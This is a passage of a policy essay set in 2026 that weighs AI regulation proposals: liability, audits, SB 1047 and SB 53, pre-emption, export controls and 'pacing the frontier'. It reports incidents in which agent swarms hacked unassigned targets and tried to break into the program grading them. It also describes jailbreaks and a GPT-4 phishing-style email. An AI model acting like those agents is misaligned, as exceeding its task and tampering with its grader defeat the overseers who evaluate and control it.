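Screening DNA orders is slightly more restrictive. Laboratories usually buy synthetic DNA from specialist companies. Under a screening rule, these companies compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Crawford supports this, as does Dean Ball, who called for it in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* in June 2026. Noah Smith, an economics blogger sympathetic to both movements, argued in 2023 that language models would not destroy the human race, but by 2026 he was worried that somebody would use AI to help make a deadly virus.

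Screening inconveniences few honest customers, and it works whether a criminal got the design from an AI system or a textbook. But it has to cover nearly every seller. If companies with 90% of the market screen their orders, a terrorist can buy from the other 10%, so a voluntary scheme will stop far fewer than 90% of attempts.

### Transparency

A transparency rule requires a company to publish how it tests its models for catastrophic risks and how it handles those risks. An incident-reporting rule requires it to tell the government when something goes seriously wrong. Neither rule sets an acceptable level of risk.

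Ball proposed a federal version in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* in the autumn of 2025. Companies that spend heavily on AI research would have to disclose how they evaluate and reduce the most serious dangers. Companies with many users would have to publish a "model spec", a document describing how they want their models to behave, and explain what they change for children. Ball separated the two duties because some companies should have only one of them. Character.AI had many users for its companion chatbots but probably spent too little on research to count as a frontier developer. Safe Superintelligence was spending heavily on research but planned to release nothing until it had built a superintelligence.

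Ball thought the evidence that AI could help with cyberattacks and dangerous biology justified modest action. He also thought officials would probably do more harm than good by telling developers how to reduce those risks.

Shakeel Hashim criticized this sort of gradualism in Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up*. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted to begin with transparency and add binding rules once transparency had produced evidence, but he also expected powerful AI within a year or two. California took almost three years after ChatGPT's release to pass a fairly light transparency law, and Hashim asked why anyone should expect stricter rules in less than a year. The timing is a serious problem, but it is a reason to pass stricter rules alongside transparency rather than drop transparency.

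By June 2026 Ball had also decided that published plans were not enough, because outsiders could not tell whether companies followed them. Companies also planned to use their strongest models internally to build the next ones, and the public would see very little of that work.

### Liability and insurance

Liability makes a developer pay for harm after it happens. Klein argued for it in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Klein on existential risk from AI* (July 2023). A microwave oven's manufacturer owes nothing if someone hits a person with the oven, but it pays if the oven explodes because of bad design. Klein would hold AI developers responsible for harm they could reasonably have predicted, prevented or tested for, and let courts decide what "reasonably" means. A company that expects a court to read its internal emails has a reason to finish its tests rather than rush to beat Google.

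He did not think the models of 2023 could give real help with biological weapons. If they could, he said, releasing them would be negligent, because their makers knew that users could "jailbreak" them (trick them into ignoring their restrictions).

Ball's 2025 proposal also relies on liability. It leaves compensation to the common law, the rules that judges have built up case by case. Insurance, which Crawford has also discussed, makes liability affect companies before an accident happens. Because insurers have to pay for accidents, they charge careless companies more and may refuse to cover a company that does not test.

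Liability works badly for the largest harms, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion releases a model with a one in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the company can lose only $100 billion, so its expected loss is $100 million. A purely selfish company would spend at most $100 million to remove the danger, even though removing it is worth $1 billion to society. Compulsory insurance helps only if insurers can cover the full $1 trillion, and lawsuits would be impossible after human extinction because nobody would survive to bring them.

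### Testing before release

Klein's boldest idea was to require that AI systems be interpretable before companies could release them. A system is interpretable if its makers can use its inner workings to explain why it did what it did. In 2023 nobody could do this for a large language model. Klein knew that, and thought Congress could win a political fight for such a rule even if it temporarily made the major systems illegal. He reasoned that voters would reject a pause justified by the fear that AI might kill everybody, but would accept a demand that a product work properly before it goes on sale. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, wanted something similar, although experts had told him it might be impossible.

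Klein's proposal is clever politics, but strange from a future co-author of *Abundance*, because a requirement that nobody can meet is a ban until somebody finds a way to meet it. He suggested applying it particularly to certain uses of AI, which would make it less sweeping. It also has an advantage over a simple delay, because it would have given companies a very strong reason to pay for interpretability research.

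He was less confident about audits, in which outside experts try to make a model do something dangerous before its public release. He liked the idea, but conversations with auditors had left him unconvinced that anyone understood the models well enough. He worried about "audit washing", in which a model passes an inspection that proves little and everyone relaxes. He also asked how anyone could audit a system that kept learning after its release. He thought audits made a lot of sense if AI improved slowly, but that there might be no good policies at all if it improved very fast.

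Ball's plan of June 2026 deals with part of this by auditing companies instead of models. Ball and Ramakrishnan had already argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that the law should cover large developers, not particular models or uses. Under the 2026 plan, the government would license private organisations to check whether each company follows its own safety plan and how it uses AI to build better AI. The checks could run continuously, with AI doing some of the work. That would suit a future in which models change daily or differ for every user.

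Ball prefers private auditors because they can pay staff far more than the civil service can and buy computing power quickly. He also thinks foreign governments would trust them more than an agency that answers to an American president. One objection is that companies would be judged by rules they wrote themselves. Ball replies that nobody yet knows how to write better ones, and that auditors might develop common standards within a few years.

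A harder problem with the plan is who chooses the auditor. If companies pick and pay their own, the most lenient auditor will attract the most customers. Credit-rating agencies worked under that arrangement before 2008 and gave high ratings to bad mortgage securities. The government could withdraw a lax auditor's licence, but only if it employed people who could recognise a lax audit. Ball wants private auditors partly because such people are unlikely to work for the government.

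A bipartisan bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would create auditors of this kind. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) defended the bill by pointing out that public companies do not get to decide whether their own accounts deserve a clean audit. Ball disclosed that he is affiliated with Fathom, an organisation that promotes such auditors, and that he was about to join OpenAI when he wrote the plan. He is now OpenAI's head of strategic futures, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026).

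### Export controls and licences

Export controls make sellers get permission before they ship advanced AI chips to certain countries. Chips are easier to control than software because they are physical objects that come from a few factories. Smith and the Institute for Progress both want to keep the best chips from China. People who like technology can easily accept this precaution because it slows a rival and places little burden on American AI developers, but it does nothing about the dangers of American models.

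In June 2026 the government used the same tool on a model, Anthropic's newly released Fable 5. Officials believed users had partly jailbroken it and ordered Anthropic to withhold it from everyone who was not an American citizen. Cowen, who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Board, explained in The Free Press that the only practical way to comply was to take the model down. He warned that such a move could cripple AI progress in the United States and around the world. Ball reports that OpenAI then limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies at the government's request.

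Officially this was not licensing. An executive order of the same month set up a voluntary programme for sharing models with federal evaluators and, according to a Hoover Institution paper, explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing. Ball argued that the government had created a licensing system anyway, and a bad one, because not even the administration knew what a company had to do to get approval. He thought the fears behind it were legitimate. He blamed the officials and allies who had spent the previous year playing down the risk, which left the government unprepared when the danger arrived.

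Klein had explained in 2023 why openly licensing AI developers would struggle in Congress. Allowing only trusted organisations to build AI makes obvious sense if it is a weapon, but if it is the most important consumer product of the age, a licence looks like a government-protected monopoly for companies with enough lawyers to get one. He expected politicians to see AI as a consumer product until something went wrong, and then to react in proportion to the harm. A three-day blackout in Houston would lead to rules about AI in power grids, while a million deaths might make licensing possible.

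Cowen has a different objection. In a March 2026 column excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *The AI arms race* (2026), he argues that the biggest risk is that the government with the most powerful AI might become "the bad guy itself". A licensing system would give that government more power. He recommends accelerating the technology but being careful about how the military buys it.

| Precaution | Supporters | Opponents and doubters |
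|---|---|---|
| Alignment research and defensive technology | Cowen, Crawford, Pethokoukis, Institute for Progress | Hardly anyone |
| Screening of DNA orders | Crawford, Ball | Hardly anyone |
| Transparency and incident reporting | Ball | Hashim, who thinks it too slow on its own |
| Liability and insurance | Klein, Crawford, Ball since 2025 | Ball in 2024 |
| Testing and outside audits | Crawford, Ball | Klein, who doubted in 2023 that auditors understood the models |
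| Compulsory interpretability | Klein | Anyone who wants current models on sale |
| Chip export controls | Smith, Institute for Progress | Crawford opposes the related idea of licensing chips |
| Licences for models or training | None of these writers | Cowen, Crawford and Ball, with Klein doubtful |

Yglesias takes the possibility of an AI catastrophe seriously, and once defended the *Terminator* films as a decent introduction to it. But he writes more about the politics and economics of AI than about the design of particular rules, so it is harder to tell which precautions he accepts.

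### California's two bills

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, is popular with abundance writers for his housing laws. His SB 35 of 2017 required cities that had fallen behind on their housing targets to approve certain projects that met written standards, without the discretionary hearings at which neighbours could stop them. In February 2024 he introduced SB 1047, an AI safety bill that appalled many of the same writers.

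Hyperdimensional's *California's Effort to Strangle AI* quotes the bill's original text. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and any others that performed as well. Before training one, a developer had to certify, under penalty of perjury, that it could reasonably rule out a "hazardous capability", such as substantial help with a mass-casualty weapon or with cyberattacks that do $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure. A developer who could not certify this had to meet many other conditions, including being able to shut the model down completely.

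Ball objected that nobody could honestly give such a guarantee. He told GPT-4, in broken English, that he was the IT director of a wastewater plant and needed all the employees to reset their passwords. The model wrote a polished email that would be useful to a real IT director but also to a hacker. In April 2024, Cowen brought the argument to a wider audience by publishing Ball's email on Marginal Revolution as *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)* (2024). In it, Ball says the models the bill envisions, which commit crimes on their own or escape from data centres, are "the stuff of science fiction, codified in law".

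Wiener amended the bill heavily, partly at Anthropic's suggestion. The amended bill required developers to take "reasonable care" to avoid an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A staff analysis for the California State Assembly said the requirements were not onerous. They applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, largely matched what developers already claimed to do, and called for a shutdown switch only for models that the developer controlled.

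Ball still opposed the bill, for reasons he gives in Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended*. He argued that it required companies to meet safety standards that did not exist, and that a new state board would end up inventing them. Courts would decide what counted as reasonable care, and he thought their decisions would be unpredictable. He also worried that developers of open-weight models might be liable for what strangers did with modified copies. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* reports that Wiener told sceptical start-up founders he supported open source.

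Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, and wanted rules for high-risk uses instead (Fortune (2024) quotes the message). This was a weak reason, because the same model can write a shopping list and help with a virus, so the danger depends on what the model can do. His other objection, that the bill did not rest on an empirical study of where AI was heading, was fairer, and he appointed a group of experts to do one. Wiener based SB 53 on their report, and Newsom signed the new bill exactly a year after the veto.

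| | SB 1047, final version | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers of models that cost over $100 million to train | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations, with extra duties if yearly revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Safety plan | Write one and publish it with redactions | Large developers must write one, publish it and follow it |
| Legal standard | Reasonable care to avoid critical harm | The company's own plan |
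| Outside checks | Yearly audits | None required, but large developers must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved |
| Reports | Safety plan to the attorney general without redactions | A public report before each release, and reports to the state on serious incidents and on risks from internal use |
| Shutdown switch | Required | Not required |

The critics of SB 1047 mostly liked its successor. Ball based his federal proposal partly on it, and in 2026 he wanted Congress to apply such laws nationwide. The libertarian Reason Foundation praised it in *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. According to Lawfare, the law mostly requires what Anthropic and a few others already did, but it also binds developers, such as xAI, that had not followed the best safety practices.

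The law's threshold may become outdated. Ball points out that developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computing. If the amount they need falls by two thirds each year, a model that takes 2 × 10^26 operations in 2025 would take about 2 × 10^25 in 2027, and the law would no longer cover it.

Critics of SB 1047 mocked the part about AI systems that break the law by themselves as science fiction, but it has proved more realistic than they expected. The Harvard Crimson lists a July 2026 hack by hundreds of rogue OpenAI test agents among the year's cyberattacks. Ball now works for OpenAI.

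### Overriding the states

Ball and Rozenshtein (2024) argued in *Congress Should Preempt State AI Safety Legislation* that only Congress should regulate AI models. Pre-emption is when a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Companies sell the same model in every state, so the strictest state could set the rules for the whole country, or 50 sets of rules could conflict.

Abundance writers should recognise this argument, since Wiener's housing laws similarly let the state override cities that block what it needs. But SB 35 replaced local discretion with a written standard. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, and the Institute for Law & AI says their plan would have replaced most targeted state rules with nothing. They later shortened the period to five years and tied it to new money from the federal broadband programme whose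 14 stages Klein and Thompson complain about. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

Ball's narrower proposal that autumn would bar states for three years from passing laws that targeted AI developers on algorithmic pricing, discrimination, disclosure or mental health. General laws on subjects such as privacy and consumer protection would still apply, and states could still regulate how their own schools or therapists used AI. In return, developers would accept his transparency rules. Ball admitted that overriding the states works best when people agree on the right national policy, and that they do not agree about AI.

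President Trump tried to override state AI laws by executive order in December 2025, and in March 2026 he asked Congress for a single national standard. In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would suspend state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Ball called the draft imperfect but a "giant leap", because it would regulate frontier companies much as he had suggested.

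The offers to safety campaigners have since improved. By September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would override state laws but also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. After the midterms, Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, saw a chance for lighter rules because Trump could veto any bill.

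A national law makes sense for a product that companies sell nationally. But if Congress suspends state laws first and promises to write federal ones later, nobody has much reason to keep the promise. Starting the federal duties on the same day that the state ones end would be much better for safety.

### Why review AI models but not solar farms?

People who want to cut environmental review need a reason to accept any review of AI. One reason is that people could lose much more from AI. Irreversibility alone doesn't separate the two cases, because a badly placed solar farm could permanently wipe out a local population of tortoises. The size of the possible loss justifies checks for catastrophe, but not checks for every other complaint about AI, such as bias or lost jobs.

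Harm to third parties does not separate them either. A motorway hurts its neighbours too, and so do a data centre's gas generators.

The harm from delay is a better reason. If a solar farm waits five years for a permit, power stations may burn gas in the meantime. Testing a model might take two months. Ball objects that developers recover much of their training costs in the few months before competitors catch up. If competitors take six months to catch up, a two-month test uses up a third of that time. But if every developer faces the same test, competitors are delayed too, and each company keeps most of its lead.

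However, a short review may not stay short. Crawford explained why in his 2023 essay *Who regulates the regulators?*, which looked at ethics boards, drug approval, nuclear licensing and environmental review. Officials get blamed for approving something harmful, but hardly anyone notices what they delay, so they keep asking for more evidence. AI reviewers would have no obvious reason to behave differently.

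Precautions also differ in who can stop a project, and on what grounds. Environmental review lets many opponents sue. SB 53 lets nobody block a release, and even the final SB 1047 did not require the state's permission, so comparing that bill with environmental review was unfair. The original SB 1047 was closer, because it required a certificate before training began. The federal system of June 2026 is the closest to what abundance writers hate, because officials could refuse a model without a published standard or a deadline. Cowen and Ball were consistent when they attacked it.

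The principle of punishing bad outcomes conflicts with the worry about irreversible harm, because for the worst dangers it is too late to act after the harm has happened. Anyone who takes both seriously will want a check in advance, with written standards, a time limit and one body that decides. SB 35 did roughly this for housing, but nobody has a test for dangerous models that is as good as a city planner's measurement of a building's height.

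Crawford fits the principle best. He opposes review and approval for drugs, reactors and AI, and prefers liability, insurance and testing. His consistency has a drawback, because these alternatives all work best when people can survive the first failure.

Klein's views on liability fit as well, but his support for compulsory interpretability does not. Imposing a standard that no AI developer could meet might have held back AI, as he and Thompson say excessive caution held back nuclear power. He could defend the requirement by arguing that AI is far more dangerous than a reactor, but in 2023 he defended it mainly because it would slow AI in a way voters would accept.

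Smith and the Institute for Progress support chip export controls, a permit system in which officials decide who may buy which chips. This exception is reasonable because the controls are meant to keep the chips from a military rival, and penalties for harmful outcomes could not be enforced against China's army afterwards.

Ball has moved the furthest. In August 2024 he said that policy should respond to known facts and promised to change his mind if the facts changed, and he has since changed it. He told 80,000 Hours that his big concern was locking society into a bad arrangement, which applies the argument from irreversible harm to regulation. That concern is consistent with his three-year limit on overriding the states, but not with his wish to make the transparency rules permanent.

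Two of his other positions are harder to reconcile. In 2024 he attacked SB 1047 because courts would have to decide what "reasonable care" meant. A year later he trusted the common law to handle harm from AI, even though its ordinary test for negligence is reasonable care. He acknowledges that he changed his mind about the common law, but the change removes one of his main objections to the amended bill.

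His plan for auditors also allows the government to require certification before the largest companies can work in AI at all. That is a licence, even if a private body issues it. It is still better than the system he criticises, because a certified company could release a new model without asking anyone's permission. But an auditor could shut down a company by withdrawing its certificate, which is a far stronger power than anything in SB 1047.

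## The 2026 proposals to slow frontier AI

Private auditors and published safety plans would check how carefully a company builds AI, but they would not limit how fast it builds. In 2026 people inside the leading companies began asking for ways to set such a limit. This was awkward for writers who favour speed, because they had opposed several rules partly on the grounds that they burdened developers.

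### A request from inside the companies

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, which has 1,386 signatures. The signatories include Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence. They warned that companies might soon automate AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than anyone could learn to understand or control it.

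They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and legal tools for a slowdown, because competition makes it very hard for any company or country to slow down alone. They did not ask for the slowdown itself. Shengjia Zhao of Meta AI added that a slowdown would work only internationally, and that doing it badly could make things worse.

*Pacing* means deliberately slowing the development of frontier models so that safety work can keep up, whereas a pause would stop development. In a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, compared a pause to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to keeping the brakes connected and not attaching a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 miles an hour to 10,000. Another commenter said they had no idea how anyone would measure the speed limit.

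Unlike the biologists of the Asilomar conference, who halted their riskiest experiments, most of the signatories went on with their work.

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for an actual slowdown, for two reasons. The first, he wrote, was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and that were unrelated to their task. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the group, and the swarm tried to break into the program that was grading it.

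Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. Amodei worried that a more capable swarm with the same faults might, within 6 to 12 months, take over much of the world's internet-connected machinery and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He said milder incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

His plan has three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the same access as an employee. Anthropic promised to allow this immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree, with their governments' help, on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

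Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when an open letter called for one, because nobody could have used the time well. The models were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, so studying them for signs of danger would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do misbehave in ways researchers can examine. If he is right, pacing meets one of the conditions for a worthwhile delay, which is that people learn something in the meantime. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

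The essay came out during a week of public alarm. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, had resigned from Anthropic and, in a post that drew 170 million views, accused it and OpenAI of gambling with everyone's lives. Noah Smith was puzzled that this resignation caused such a stir when earlier ones had not. In *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, Smith (2026) points to a large 2024 survey in which the typical AI researcher already put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 5 to 10%. Senator Bernie Sanders reacted to the alarm by starting to draft a bill to ban superintelligence, with prison sentences of 20 years.

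Sam Altman wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and that OpenAI had been discussing it for weeks (quoted in Gupta (2026), *Elon Musk, Sam Altman back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call to slow*). Murphy (2026) reported the same day, in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, that Elon Musk also backed the call. Two days earlier, Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang had publicly opposed slowing down. Neither the American nor the Chinese government took up the proposal that weekend, according to Parekh (2026) in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*.

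### What six weeks buys

On 30 November Amodei published a more detailed sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He still calls stopping or pausing AI both infeasible and undesirable. He wants a law that includes a speed limit. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models.

Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Parekh (2026) reports in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that the company also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data.

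In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) discusses the effect of delaying an Anthropic training run by six weeks. He gives an estimate by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. In the group's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

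Waiting periods do more, because they slow the process by which AI improves AI, but researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model to estimate when superintelligence would arrive.

| Wait before a new model can help with AI research | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
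|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

The two sets of figures agree partly because they come from one model, and Lifland warns that the uncertainty is wide. Nobody has shown how these measures would produce the extra year or two that Amodei said would make a difference. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had earlier compared the industry to a car driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour, which Amodei proposed to slow to 50. After reading the sequel, he changed the proposed speed to 85. The announcement does not seem to have frightened investors. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% that morning.

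The delay would also do little harm compared with extinction, even by the standards of people who want cures quickly. About 60 million people die each year, so about 21 million die in 126 days. If advanced AI would have prevented a tenth of those deaths, the delay would lead to about 2 million more deaths, or 0.025% of the world's population. Someone who cares only about people alive today should therefore accept the delay if it lowers the chance of human extinction by more than one in 4,000. If AI would have prevented half of the deaths, the threshold is about one in 800.

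These thresholds are low, but a delay meets them only if companies use the time for safety work and that work succeeds. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts without argument that the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks a high degree of confidence would take many years. On that view, a four-month delay would be useful mainly as practice at slowing down.

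### Could anything slow AI down?

Tyler Cowen writes in an August column in The Free Press that when a friend asked in a group chat what could stop or significantly slow AI, he answered "Not much". He says that AI has cleared many of its major hurdles and has a clear path ahead. Amazon, eBay and Google kept growing after the dot-com crash, and builders kept building homes after the housing crash. Cowen infers that AI would similarly survive the bankruptcy of one or more AI companies.

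That is a good argument about bankruptcies but a much weaker one against a deliberate limit, because engineers can start again with cheaper equipment after a crash, whereas a law may prevent them from doing so. Cowen allows that politics will affect the exact speed of AI progress. But in June he feared that the order against Anthropic's Fable 5 could cripple that progress around the world, and a government that could cripple AI could presumably also slow it.

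Cowen's forecast has held up well so far. Five weeks after the column, the heads of the biggest AI companies were calling for a slowdown, and by December they had produced a delay of only days, according to Lifland's group. But if nothing can slow AI, that shows only that attempts at pacing are futile. Cowen needs the argument about rivals to show that they are harmful.

In *Superintelligence soon*, Pethokoukis (2026) criticizes *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's sequel to *AI 2027*. *AI 2040* sets out plans for an international slowdown. Pethokoukis thinks its economic argument is poor even if its technological one is right, so he doubts the policies it supports. He adapts a courtroom rule that lets jurors disregard everything said by a witness who has lied about one important fact. In his version, readers can reasonably treat a whole scenario as absurd if one of its key premises is plainly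 absurd.

The rule is too harsh for forecasts, because a scenario can be wrong about one thing and right about another. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) separates three claims that people often treat as one: that AI will soon automate AI research, that superintelligence will quickly follow, and that it will transform the world very soon afterwards. Poor economics mostly undermines the last claim, because weak links can hold back an economy without holding back the AI. Pethokoukis would have a stronger case if AI earned so little that companies could no longer afford bigger data centres, since that would also delay automated AI research and superintelligence.

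On 19 September, Alex Tabarrok, the pro-growth economist who runs Marginal Revolution with Cowen, posted a long, more alarmed passage by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, titled *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Tabarrok, 2026). Aaronson says that the Singularity, a period of runaway technological change, has already started. He no longer expects ever to be needed to prove a theorem, and says that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, was right about the greatest challenge of our lifetimes. Tabarrok added no comment, so the post is evidence that he found the passage worth reading, but not that he agrees with it.

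### The race with China

In his March 2026 column on the arms race, Cowen argued that a country that slows AI will lose to rivals that don't. This counts against pacing only if China is close enough to catch up and the United States has no other way to hold it back and no prospect of an agreement.

Amodei disputes the first two points. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei argues that America can restrain China in other ways and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. He asks Congress to pass three bills that would tighten controls on chips and the machines that make them.

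The size of America's lead over China matters more for large measures than for small ones. If the lead is eight months, delaying one training run uses up about three days of it, a 14-day waiting period about five weeks, and a 60-day waiting period about four months, or half the lead. The race with China is therefore a weak argument against what Anthropic has done so far, but a fairly serious one against the law Amodei wants, at least if China does not slow down too. A pause of several years by the United States alone would use up the whole lead.

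Lifland accepts that last point but reaches the opposite conclusion to Cowen's. He thinks the world needs an international agreement, because making superintelligence safe would take many years and America's lead is much shorter than that. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that America is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as America could without losing.

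The plan risks letting Chinese developers catch up during the talks, which would give their government less reason to sign an agreement. But a country that races ahead while asking others to slow down is not very convincing.

This dispute rests on a disagreement about what the winner gets. Cowen's worry about which government will hold the most powerful AI assumes that somebody will control it. If nobody can control the system that wins the race, it makes little difference which country built it, and both governments would be better off if neither finished. The subtitle of Smith's September post calls for making China "properly scared". A Chinese leadership that feared losing control of its own systems would have a selfish reason to slow down, so American diplomacy would do better to encourage that fear than to appeal to goodwill.

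International cooperation on AI already looks more possible than it did to Cowen in 2023, when he saw no hope of an agreement. In September 2026 the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI. In a footnote to his second essay, Amodei welcomes a hotline through which the two countries are to report AI incidents to each other.

A hotline, however, only lets one government warn the other. It doesn't commit either to slowing AI development. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 and did not sign their first limits on long-range missiles until 1972. Nine years would be far too slow for Amodei, who was worried about the next 6 to 12 months. Negotiators would also have to find a way to check compliance. Satellite images can reveal missile silos and large data centres, but they can't show whether the researchers inside a data centre are letting a new model design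 its successor.

Amodei wants to negotiate with China while denying it the best chips. Withholding the chips may annoy the Chinese government, but it gives the United States something to offer in exchange for a verified slowdown.

### Is an intelligence explosion near?

Amodei's fear of runaway progress depends on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its successor, which then designs the next. If each generation arrives faster than the last, AI might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a year or less, a jump called an intelligence explosion. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a company that hands a growing share of AI development to AI systems. Anthropic says that full self-improvement has not happened and is not inevitable, but could come before most institutions are ready.

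Ramez Naam, a futurist who predicted the boom in solar power and batteries, doubts that an intelligence explosion is close. In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (Naam, 2026), published on Smith's blog, he estimates that the feedback from better AI to faster AI research would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself.

A simple example shows why the strength of the feedback matters. Suppose ten units of progress help researchers make two more, those two produce another 0.4, and so on. The total levels off at 12.5. If ten units produce only one more, the total levels off at about 11.1. The process keeps itself going only if ten units produce at least ten more. Naam estimates that today's AI falls somewhere between the first two cases, where self-improvement speeds up progress moderately and then fades out.

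*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) summarises several reasons Naam gave. OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of the research process. Each gain in capability speeds up research by less than the one before, and keeping up the pace takes exponentially more computing power and money. Naam also saw no sign that AI progress was accelerating, though he conceded that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he might be doing the same.

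The claim about acceleration now looks wrong. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an assessment of Anthropic in November. METR was confident that progress had accelerated in late 2025 and that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. Smith warns that outsiders must take much of this on trust, because METR used Anthropic's own capability index and unpublished data.

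But Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, two economists who also doubt that an explosion is coming, accept that progress has accelerated. They find that each unit of progress has required more research spending, and they estimate that new ideas in AI are probably getting harder to find.

The 80% figure is AI's share of the speed-up, not of all progress. If research were moving one and a half times as fast as before, AI would account for 0.4 of the 1.5, or about 27% of total progress. In the simple version of Naam's feedback, AI's contribution is 10 to 20%. The two estimates differ by less than the online argument suggests, and neither implies that an explosion has begun.

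The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects the feedback to get much stronger. In 2023 AI could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 it solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. Patel argues that AI research is like mathematics because researchers can check the results, so AI systems get thousands of rounds of practice. He thinks that once AI matches the best human researchers, better training methods will arrive far faster, and he expects superintelligence by 2030.

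The comparison with mathematics is good but incomplete. A computer can often check a proof quickly and with little computing power, whereas testing an idea for training large models may tie up thousands of chips for weeks. Faster thinking alone does not remove this constraint, which is Naam's point about resources. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) also addresses a complaint from a reader who uses AI at work every day and sees nothing of the kind. Patel has himself long argued that current models are less productive because they lack basic abilities to learn.

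The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan makes the most useful sceptical argument. He says delegating tasks to AI is not the same as automating a whole process, and automating a process does not necessarily speed up progress, let alone cause an explosion. A year earlier, many people expected the output of software companies to explode once AI wrote nearly all the code. Many teams have since reached that point, but they ship products only moderately faster. Narayanan expects people to keep doing the parts of research that are hard to specify, and he thinks this bottleneck is good because it keeps them in control.

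For that reason he would regulate fully autonomous self-improvement, which he considers a better target than superintelligence or the amount of computing power a company uses. A prominent sceptic of the explosion therefore supports something close to Amodei's speed limit. Naam's figures also make such a rule easier to accept. If AI speeds up research only modestly, holding back each new model for 60 days gives up a small part of a small gain. The rule would delay a lot of progress only if the feedback is strong, which is when people would most want it. Sceptics can still object to the enforcement, since someone would have to monitor researchers' daily work inside private companies.

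Smith now doubts that an intelligence explosion is the right thing to argue about. He explained his view in September, when he introduced Naam's post and said he was agnostic. He wrote that AI is already superhuman in many respects and will probably soon be so in most or all of them, and that the AI of 2040 will look godlike whether or not an intelligence explosion happens in 2027.

He is right about many dangers. A model that is good enough at biology could help a terrorist with a virus, whether it improved suddenly or gradually. But timing matters a great deal for pacing. If superhuman AI arrives in 2035 instead of 2027, alignment researchers get eight more years, and diplomats get nearly as long as the superpowers needed to move from a hotline to limits on missiles. Much of the proposed slowdown would be unnecessary if AI arrived slowly, and Anthropic's version would be far too small if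 it arrived fast.

### Slowing down to go faster

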